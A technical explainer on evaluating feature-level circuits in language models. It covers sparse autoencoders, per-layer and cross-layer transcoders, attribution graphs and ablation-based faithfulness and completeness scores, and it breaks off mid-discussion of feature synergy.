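# Evaluating feature-level circuits built from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

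## What feature circuits are and what has to be checked

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers decide how to train the model, but they do not write the computations it learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct those computations from the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers computed inside the model as it runs. Much of this work produces circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computational graph that researchers propose as the explanation of some behaviour. Its nodes are components or representations, and its edges are the influence of one node on another.

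The nodes of a feature-level circuit are features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, learned by an auxiliary network, that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can describe, such as "plural subject" or "say a sport". Features make a circuit readable, but unlike the model's own parts, they come from a network that only approximates the model. A readable circuit can therefore describe a computation that the model does not perform.

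### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, and its layers work by adding to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions: each attention head computes a pattern of weights over the text so far and adds a linear function of what stands at those positions. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are its neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

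$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding of the input token. The formula leaves out normalization, which rescales the vector before a layer reads it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Since everything enters the residual stream by addition, an analyst can split it into the contributions of the components that wrote to it, and circuit analysis leans on this throughout.

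Neurons are hard to use as the nodes of a circuit because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts and no one label fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. Such a model cannot give every feature its own axis, so it has to use directions that are only nearly at right angles, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Superposition is still unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and that the methods described below can find interpretable features even without superposition.

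Another argument against neurons, that circuits made of them are too large, is now much weaker. Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its "neurons", but the nonlinearity acts on the entries in the middle of the MLP, so the meaningful axes are there. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from those middle entries in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, these circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. With a better way of scoring the nodes, they were about as small as circuits built from learned features. Neuron circuits also have no approximation error. The main remaining argument for features is that people find them easier to describe.

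### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation at one place in the model as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, defined as the part of $x$ that the features and the constant fail to reconstruct. Training reduces the error while penalizing the sum of the $f_i(x)$, which keeps most of them at zero. The set of features an SAE learns is its dictionary, and the average number active per token is its L0. For Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions,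 but the errors still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computes one activation from another. An SAE feature before an MLP and one after it are each a dense mixture of very many neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the effect of the first feature on the second depends on whatever else is in the residual stream. Researchers can measure this effect on a given input or average it over many inputs, but there is no fixed connection between the two features that holds across inputs.

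Transcoders get round this by replacing the MLP instead of describing the activations around it. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the input of one MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines the feature activations as $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the predicted output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on the size of $z$. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does.

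Now the connection between two features is simple. An earlier feature $i$ adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own encoder vector. So $i$ contributes to the input of $j$ exactly

$$z_i \,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. The first factor depends on the prompt and the second is fixed once training is over. There is no MLP nonlinearity left between the two features, because the transcoder's own threshold has taken its place. Nor did the change seem to cost anything in readability: when Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

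A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens the tie to a single layer. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who developed the approach at Anthropic, compute the features at layer $\ell$ as

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise passes it through unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then sums over the features of every layer up to that point:

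$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The loss has two parts. One is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_\ell \left\|\hat y^{\,\ell} - y^\ell\right\|^2$$

The other is a sparsity penalty on every feature $i$ in every layer:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\left\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\right\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

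The penalty uses the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors together, so training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. Because the tanh levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can give shorter circuits than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", PLTs gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next, while the CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. But because a CLT feature can write to any later layer, a CLT can also skip steps that the model really takes one at a time. A CLT also takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate decoder for every pair of reading and writing layers, so much work on open models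 uses PLTs. Even large CLTs have substantial reconstruction error. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7 per cent.

### Sparse feature circuits

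Researchers build two different objects out of these features. One is the sparse feature circuit, a subgraph of SAE features and error terms that is usually selected over a whole dataset for one task. Marks and colleagues treat the feature activations and errors from the SAE decomposition as if they were parts of the model, with each one a node at a particular token position. They then look for the nodes that affect a chosen metric.

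Take the clean prompt "The teacher" and the patch prompt "The teachers", and let the metric $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure what one feature does, run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite that feature's activation with the value it has on the patch prompt, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The resulting change in the metric is the feature's indirect effect:

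$$IE = m\left(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\right) - m\left(x_{clean}\right)$$

A large positive value means that this one feature pushes the model a good way from "is" towards "are".

Measured like this, every node costs a run of the model, and there are a great many nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which repeats the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of L0 near 100, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example differ between the two prompts and so need a score. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It takes the slope of the metric with respect to the activation, on the clean prompt, and multiplies it by the change in the activation:

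$$\widehat{IE}_{atp} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{clean}} \cdot \left(a_{patch} - a_{clean}\right)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every node at once. The estimate is good as long as the metric responds in roughly a straight line between the two values. For most SAE features and errors it does, but Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points on the way from one value to the other (ten, in their experiments):

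$$\widehat{IE}_{ig} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha)a_{patch}}\right)\cdot\left(a_{patch} - a_{clean}\right)$$

This takes more compute because nodes downstream of one another need separate passes. When there is no natural second prompt, the same formulas work with the patch value set to zero.

The scores are then averaged over the dataset. If all examples follow one template, so that the subject is always in the same position, the scores can be averaged separately at each position; otherwise the effects are summed across positions first. Nodes that score above a threshold enter the circuit, and edges are selected using a similar estimate. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like does"), Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 86 nodes that suggests two routes. In the first, features detect the subject's number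 and promote matching verbs in general. The second also starts with features that detect the subject's number, but then uses features that detect the clause boundary to carry the number to the end of the clause. Some of the 86 nodes are error terms, which the circuit does not explain.

With paired prompts, the scores measure how much each feature contributes to the difference in the model's output between the two prompts. A feature that fires equally on "The teacher" and "The teachers" therefore has an indirect effect of zero, even if the model can't produce a verb without it.

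### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and is meant to explain why the model produced a particular token at a particular position. It has four kinds of node: input token embeddings, active transcoder features, error nodes and output logits. Its edges are the linear effects of one node on another, computed without a second prompt for comparison.

The construction begins with the replacement model, which is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoders' reconstruction. Attention runs as usual. Because this model runs on its own reconstructions, each of which is slightly off, later transcoders receive inputs of a kind they never saw in training, and the errors compound.

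To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. At every layer and position, they subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. Error nodes influence later nodes but receive no influence, since nothing in the graph accounts for their values. They also freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values. Each attention head then multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix and each normalization layer divides by a constant, so the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds.

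That makes the edges easy to define. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

the source's activation times a "virtual weight". For a CLT, the virtual weight adds up everything that the source writes at the layers before the target reads:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\,\ell\to\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

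The middle factor $J$ is a matrix that maps a vector from the source's position to the target's. It sums over all routes through residual connections and frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features. An edge is therefore a direct effect, and an indirect effect appears as a path of several edges. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term. If the source and target are also at the same position and no attention head is on the route between them, the edge reduces to the activation times the dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues use, up to the frozen normalization.

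A feature's preactivation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

A feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. (The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* sums only the virtual weights, but by definition an edge also includes the activations.) The edges add up this way because the preactivation is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each carried forward by fixed linear maps. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Suppose a feature has edges of 3.0 and 1.5 from two earlier features, −0.5 from a third and 1.0 from an error node. Its preactivation is 5.0, and the graph explains all of it except the 1.0 from the error node.

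Bias terms also contribute, but they belong to no source node. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image diffusion models, combines biases and other constants into one number per target and keeps it outside the sum.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built such graphs for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. They traced back from the logits that covered 95 per cent of the next-token probability, or from the top ten if that was fewer, and kept at most the 7,500 most influential features. A graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters. Even for a short prompt, the graph is far too big to read, so analysts prune it by influence on the output, which removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and about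 99.8 per cent of the edges. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

For example, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit.

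Because such accounts freeze the attention patterns, they do not explain why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

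### Why an exact match is no evidence

On its own prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model exactly. This is not evidence for the graph, because it would be true of any graph. If $y$ is the true output of an MLP and $\hat y$ is the reconstruction, the local replacement model uses $\hat y + (y - \hat y)$, which equals $y$ for any $\hat y$. Even a dictionary of random, untrained directions would give an exact match, because the error nodes would correct all of the features' errors. Freezing doesn't affect the match either, since the frozen values are the ones the original model computed on that prompt.

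SAE circuits have the same property. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the model with all its SAEs spliced in gives the original outputs because the SAEs' reconstruction errors are added back along with the features. These errors are computed on the clean input and held fixed.

Researchers score graphs by how much influence the error nodes supply, because smaller errors are better. But even if the error were zero on all the training data, the features could reach the right activations by a different computation from the model's. For example, the functions $x$ and $x^2$ agree at 0 and 1 but differ at 2. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point with a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They hope that broad training data and the need to match every layer, instead of only the final output, will keep a CLT close to the model's own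 steps, but they say that neither guarantees it. Evidence about mechanism has to come from changing something and checking whether the model and its replacement respond alike.

### Three questions about a graph

The question of whether a circuit is right is therefore too broad. Ameisen and colleagues split it into interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness, and doubt that a single number could cover all three.

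Interpretability concerns whether people understand what the features mean and can follow the graph. Language models can grade feature descriptions, and the average path length from input to output gives some idea of a graph's complexity, but the judgement is ultimately subjective. It can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers looked at the texts that activated one feature and concluded that it detected sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all 10,000 possible problems, they saw that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Most features can't be checked against every possible input, and mislabelled features in fuzzier domains would be much harder to catch.

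Sufficiency is the extent to which the graph accounts for the model's behaviour. The strictest test is to run the replacement model without any error correction, where a single mistake anywhere can spoil the output. A less strict test is to measure the share of error nodes. Neither test applies to the simplified diagrams that readers of these papers mostly look at. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure sufficiency for those diagrams because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as "this is a math problem".

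Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the model uses the steps shown in the graph. Researchers test this by perturbing features, for instance by suppressing one, and comparing the effects with the local replacement model's predictions. This is similar to testing whether a component is necessary, but not the same. When several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, the model may still produce that answer with any one of them removed, but a correct account should include them all.

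A circuit can do well on one check and badly on another. The random dictionary above reproduces the output but explains nothing. A well-trained CLT with clear labels and few errors may still use a shortcut that the model does not. Every step shown in a graph may also be correct while most of the computation runs through error nodes.

The terms for these are easy to confuse, especially "completeness". Marks and colleagues use it for how much of the task performance survives when they ablate the circuit itself by replacing its nodes' values with their averages. The ideal is 0. Ameisen and colleagues use it for the share of the inputs to a graph's influential nodes that does not come from error nodes, and the ideal is 1. A score of 0.8 is therefore poor in the first sense, because most of the performance survives without the circuit, but respectable in the second. The names "ablation completeness"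 and "graph completeness score" distinguish the two. Arora and colleagues follow the first usage but also apply the word to attribution methods that keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues use it more loosely, for how much of a behaviour the identified components explain.

"Faithfulness" also needs care, because two papers use it in different senses, neither of which is mechanistic faithfulness. Dunefsky and colleagues use it to mean how closely a transcoder imitates one MLP. For Marks and colleagues, it is the share of task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

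## Ablating everything outside the circuit

The most direct test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still performs the task, as it should if the circuit is sufficient. Ablating a node means overwriting its activation with a value that carries no information about the particular input, usually zero or the node's average over a dataset. Researchers can also ablate the circuit itself, which should make the model fail if nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

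### Two scores from one formula

Marks and colleagues turn both ideas into numbers. Let $m$ be a metric such as the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over a dataset. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for its value when every node is fixed at its average, and $m(C)$ for its value when only the nodes of the circuit $C$ keep their own activations. Ablation faithfulness is then

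$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Ablation completeness applies the same formula to the complement, $M \setminus C$, so the circuit's nodes are fixed at their averages and everything else runs as usual.

Take an invented case. The full model scores 4.0 on the metric, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. With only the circuit left intact the score is 3.3, and with only the complement left intact it is 0.85. Then

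$$F(C) = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.8 \qquad F(M \setminus C) = \frac{0.85 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.1$$

The circuit keeps 80 per cent of the performance, and the rest of the model manages 10 per cent without it.

The formula subtracts $m(\emptyset)$ because a model with every node set to its average still has some information. Averages over a set of agreement sentences contain the information that a verb comes next and roughly which verbs are likely, but not whether a given subject is singular or plural. The score therefore reflects only what differs between the inputs, as do the effects used to select the nodes.

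Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. If some nodes outside the circuit make the right answer less likely, ablating them raises the metric above the full model's. With $m(C) = 5.4$ in the example above, faithfulness would be 1.4. This circuit matches the model about as poorly as one that scores 0.6, even though it does the task "better" than the model.

Faithfulness and completeness are sensitive to different omissions. Suppose a model does a task in two consecutive steps and the circuit contains only the first. Faithfulness will be low because the second step is missing, but completeness will look perfect because ablating the first step is enough to stop the model from doing the task. Now suppose the model has two independent routes, each able to produce the answer alone, and the circuit contains one of them. Faithfulness will be close to 1, and only the completeness score will show that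 a route is missing, because that route still works after the circuit is ablated. A completeness score of 0 is weak evidence by itself, since a circuit with just one feature would get the same score if all the relevant information passed through that feature.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In another, the verb is inside a relative clause. In the other two, the subject and verb are separated by a relative clause or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). They found circuits on one part of the data and scored them on another. They also varied the selection threshold to see how the score changed with circuit size.

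Marks and colleagues could explain most of Pythia-70M's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, and most of Gemma-2-2B's with about 500. Their neuron circuits had to be far larger, but that comparison used a weak neuron baseline, which Arora and colleagues have since revised. Completeness was also good. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes removed the model's ability to choose the verb, even with all the SAE errors left in place.

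The faithfulness result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because scoring starts at layer 2. Early features tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences use different words from the ones used to find the circuit, so there is little reason to expect early nodes to carry over. Marks and colleagues therefore left the first two of Pythia's six layers out of the test. This is sensible, but it means the circuit receives everything those layers compute, including any information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The score is evidence about the later layers, but it provides little evidence about the start of the proposed algorithm, where features detect the subject's number, because some of those features are in the excluded layers.

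Each error node counts as one node toward the circuit's size, but it is a full vector and can carry as much information as a great many features. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Also removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach.

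The difference makes sense because an error in an attention or MLP output affects only what one layer adds to the residual stream, whereas an error in the residual stream affects everything earlier layers have added that later layers still use. A forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, describes the same problem for agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating the residual error nodes completely destroyed the model's performance. A few per cent of the variance can evidently matter a great deal to the task, and some of the performance credited to small feature circuits depends on nodes that nobody can interpret.

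### The circuit people read

For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues interpret a circuit with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one with 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. They chose the thresholds to keep the number of nodes to label manageable and the faithfulness above 0.2.

The claim of "most of the performance from fewer than 100 nodes" probably describes an average over the four kinds of sentence. Agreement across a relative clause is probably one of the harder kinds, which would explain why 86 nodes reach only 0.21.

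In the invented example, where the full model scores 4.0 and the ablated one 0.5, a faithfulness of 0.21 means a score of about 1.2. The model would still favour the right verb on average, but by a much smaller margin. The faithfulness figure can't show what accounts for the missing 79 per cent. It could be many weaker features of the kinds already in the diagram, in which case the two-route account is right but includes too few features. It could also be features of some other kind, which might form a third route, or error nodes that fell below the threshold.

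Larger circuits score higher, but people have not labelled all their nodes, so the circuit that people can read is not the one that scores well. The evidence for the two routes is that the features with the largest estimated effects fit the description and that the model fails without some of them. No one has shown that features of those kinds are enough to produce the behaviour.

This happens on other tasks too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the method to temporarily ambiguous sentences, such as those where a noun first looks like the object of one verb but turns out to be the subject of another. Two of its circuits for Gemma-2-2B have a faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23. One for Pythia-70M scores 3.48, which means the circuit favours the expected continuation far more strongly than the whole model does. Lowering the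 threshold adds nodes and slowly brings the scores closer to 1, but the added nodes sometimes make the match worse. That can happen when a circuit gains a feature that promotes an answer before it gains the features that suppress it. A score at a single threshold can therefore mislead, and a curve of scores over many circuit sizes is more informative.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The formula doesn't specify what "ablated" means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this matters for an earlier generation of circuits, made of attention heads and MLPs. Its main case was a circuit in GPT-2 that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found by hand for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues had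 reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what one later component receives. Edge ablation gave much higher scores, and when Miller and colleagues also kept track of token positions, the median was well over 100 per cent. Since Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as edges at particular positions, this was the version closest to their hypothesis.
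- **Means or resampled values.** Values from a corrupted prompt, here one with three unrelated names, gave lower scores than averages.
- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position, instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies, also lowered them.
- **The dataset behind the mean.** The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.

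The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit 2, and that on another the full model has 0.5 and the circuit 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67 per cent. Dividing first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average to 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

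Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, because the score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may match it on few individual prompts, because overshoots and undershoots cancel. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the mean.

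A second circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, shows why mean ablation and resampling can give such different results. When the researchers replaced all activations in the model with their averages, accuracy was about a third, which is chance. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to zero, because those values pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero when the activations outside it were resampled this way. This does not refute the original work, which aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

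The right ablation depends on how the task is defined, even when the model's mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program. One of them computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in this model carries only information about position. Position is the same in every prompt of equal length, so resampling leaves the information intact, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge becomes part of the circuit. Similarly, zero ablation is the right choice for the IOI task if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation is right if it should include only the choice between names.

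The same issues arise for feature circuits, along with some new ones. Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for an attention head, since it means the feature is off. But a feature's mean may be a value it never takes on any real input. For example, a feature that takes the value 5 on one prompt in ten and is otherwise off has a mean of 0.5. With JumpReLU features, a nonzero mean below the threshold is a value the feature cannot take. Researchers must also decide whether to ablate the error terms, keep them as nodes or freeze them. Faithfulness scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same choices, and usually they did not.

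### Whether the same features recur

A circuit for a task is supposed to describe how the model does that task in general, but neither score tests this directly. In an appendix, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds two measures for sparse feature circuits. Consistency is whether the same features matter across examples, and specificity is whether those features matter more for the circuit's task than for other tasks.

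The experiment uses Gemma-2-2B with an SAE on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 features. On the prompts used, the share of variance the SAEs leave unexplained ranges from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22. The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions.

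For each of 1,000 examples $i$, the top 10 per cent of the scored features form a circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains the features that appear in at least half of these. Consistency, or "reuse", is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

On average over the six tasks, the task circuit contained only 17.3 per cent of the features that mattered on a typical example. The share was highest for addition, at 41 per cent, followed by the colour questions at 29 and IOI at 22. The other three tasks were between 2 and 5 per cent. Under a stricter rule that required a feature to appear in three quarters of the examples, no task exceeded 8.4 per cent.

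| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 234 | 91 to 100% on every task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

To find out whether the shared features matter, the study sets them to zero and measures accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Removing any large set of features might do some harm, so the comparison is with a random control set of the same size, drawn from other features that had a score on at least one example:

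$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions, so these small circuits contain features that the model needs. The true dependence on these features may be greater, because the SAE errors stay fixed and some information about the right answer can survive the ablation.

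The other two tasks had a necessity near zero. For the logical expressions this means little, because the model was barely better than chance even before ablation. On IOI, ablating all 256 shared features left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name practically impossible. The study concludes that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from example to example.

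This is a problem for any circuit selected over a dataset, because averaging favours features that recur, and on IOI those are not the features that determine the answer. The model could still solve every example by the same steps, using one set of features for "Mary" and another for "Jeremy", but a list of features would not show this. Agreement may be an unusually favourable task, because there are only two grammatical numbers and the same features can serve for thousands of nouns.

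The specificity gap is the difference between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits, as a share of the original accuracy. Feature circuits had a mean gap of 28.3 per cent. Ablating the addition circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. On the four colour and science tasks, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55 to 72 per cent of the accuracy, while ablating another task's circuit removed 26 to 31 per cent. The circuits are therefore partly specific, but also contain features that the model needs more generally.

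Circuits for different tasks can legitimately overlap. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share more than 85 per cent of their features, as we would expect if the model handles the two constructions in the same way. Overlap between the circuits for addition and for science questions would be harder to explain this way.

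On these measures, features did about as well as neurons, but their circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 members compared with 2,242 for neurons. The low consistency does not seem to come from dictionary size either. When three tasks were retested with SAEs four times as wide, reuse was unchanged for IOI and the colour questions and slightly lower for addition. A second attribution method gave similar rankings.

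Miller and colleagues' results raise the worry that these findings depend on the choice of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats the main experiments with averages instead of zeros and reaches the same conclusions, but only for neurons and whole components. At the settings used above, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. Broad contrasts of this kind may therefore depend less on the ablation method than the exact score of a single circuit does. However, the study covers only one model with SAEs, and its feature experiments ablate the circuit and keep the rest, so they do not show whether the shared features would be enough on their own.

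### Pruning cross-layer transcoders

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) ran the opposite test on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), keeping a small number of features and removing the others. It used public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B (about 524,000 features) and Gemma-2-2B (about 426,000) on two tasks, IOI and completing the documentation of a Python function. It selected features separately for each prompt, so a low rate of reuse across prompts would not hurt the results.

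The method keeps the $K$ highest-scoring feature occurrences, where an occurrence is one feature at one token position. The score adapts attribution patching to features that write to several layers:

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{T} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\, m$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the clean prompt and a corrupted one, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature writes at a later place $s$. The gradient is the slope of the metric with respect to the activation at $s$. The sum estimates how much this occurrence contributes to the clean answer through everything it writes.

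Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of choosing features. One baseline keeps the most active features. Another ablates features one at a time and keeps those with the largest measured effect. They judged the result by the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original model and of the replacement model restricted to the chosen features; zero would mean that the two are identical. On IOI with Llama, the averages were:

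| Features chosen by | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Single-feature ablation | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Ranking features by ablating each one and measuring the effect (bottom row) is slightly better than ranking them by a gradient estimate for the first 50 features, but it hardly improves after that. This is surprising, since measuring an effect directly would seem more reliable than estimating it. It improves so little because most single ablations had no effect at all. On an average prompt, only about 255 of roughly 4,200 active feature occurrences in Llama and 185 of roughly 5,200 in Gemma had a non-zero effect, and the method ranks the rest at random.

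Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that other features supply the same information when one is removed. The zeros alone don't prove this, because a feature that plays no part in the task would also have no effect. But the top row of the table supports their explanation. Under the attribution score, the divergence falls from 0.85 to 0.22 between 200 and 800 occurrences. That range is well past the number that have any effect individually, so many of those features must matter in combination.

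They also measured such combinations directly. The synergy of two features is the recovery of the metric with both present, minus the recovery with each alone:

$$\text{Syn}(f,g) = R(\{f,g\}) - R(\{f\}) - R(\{g\})$$

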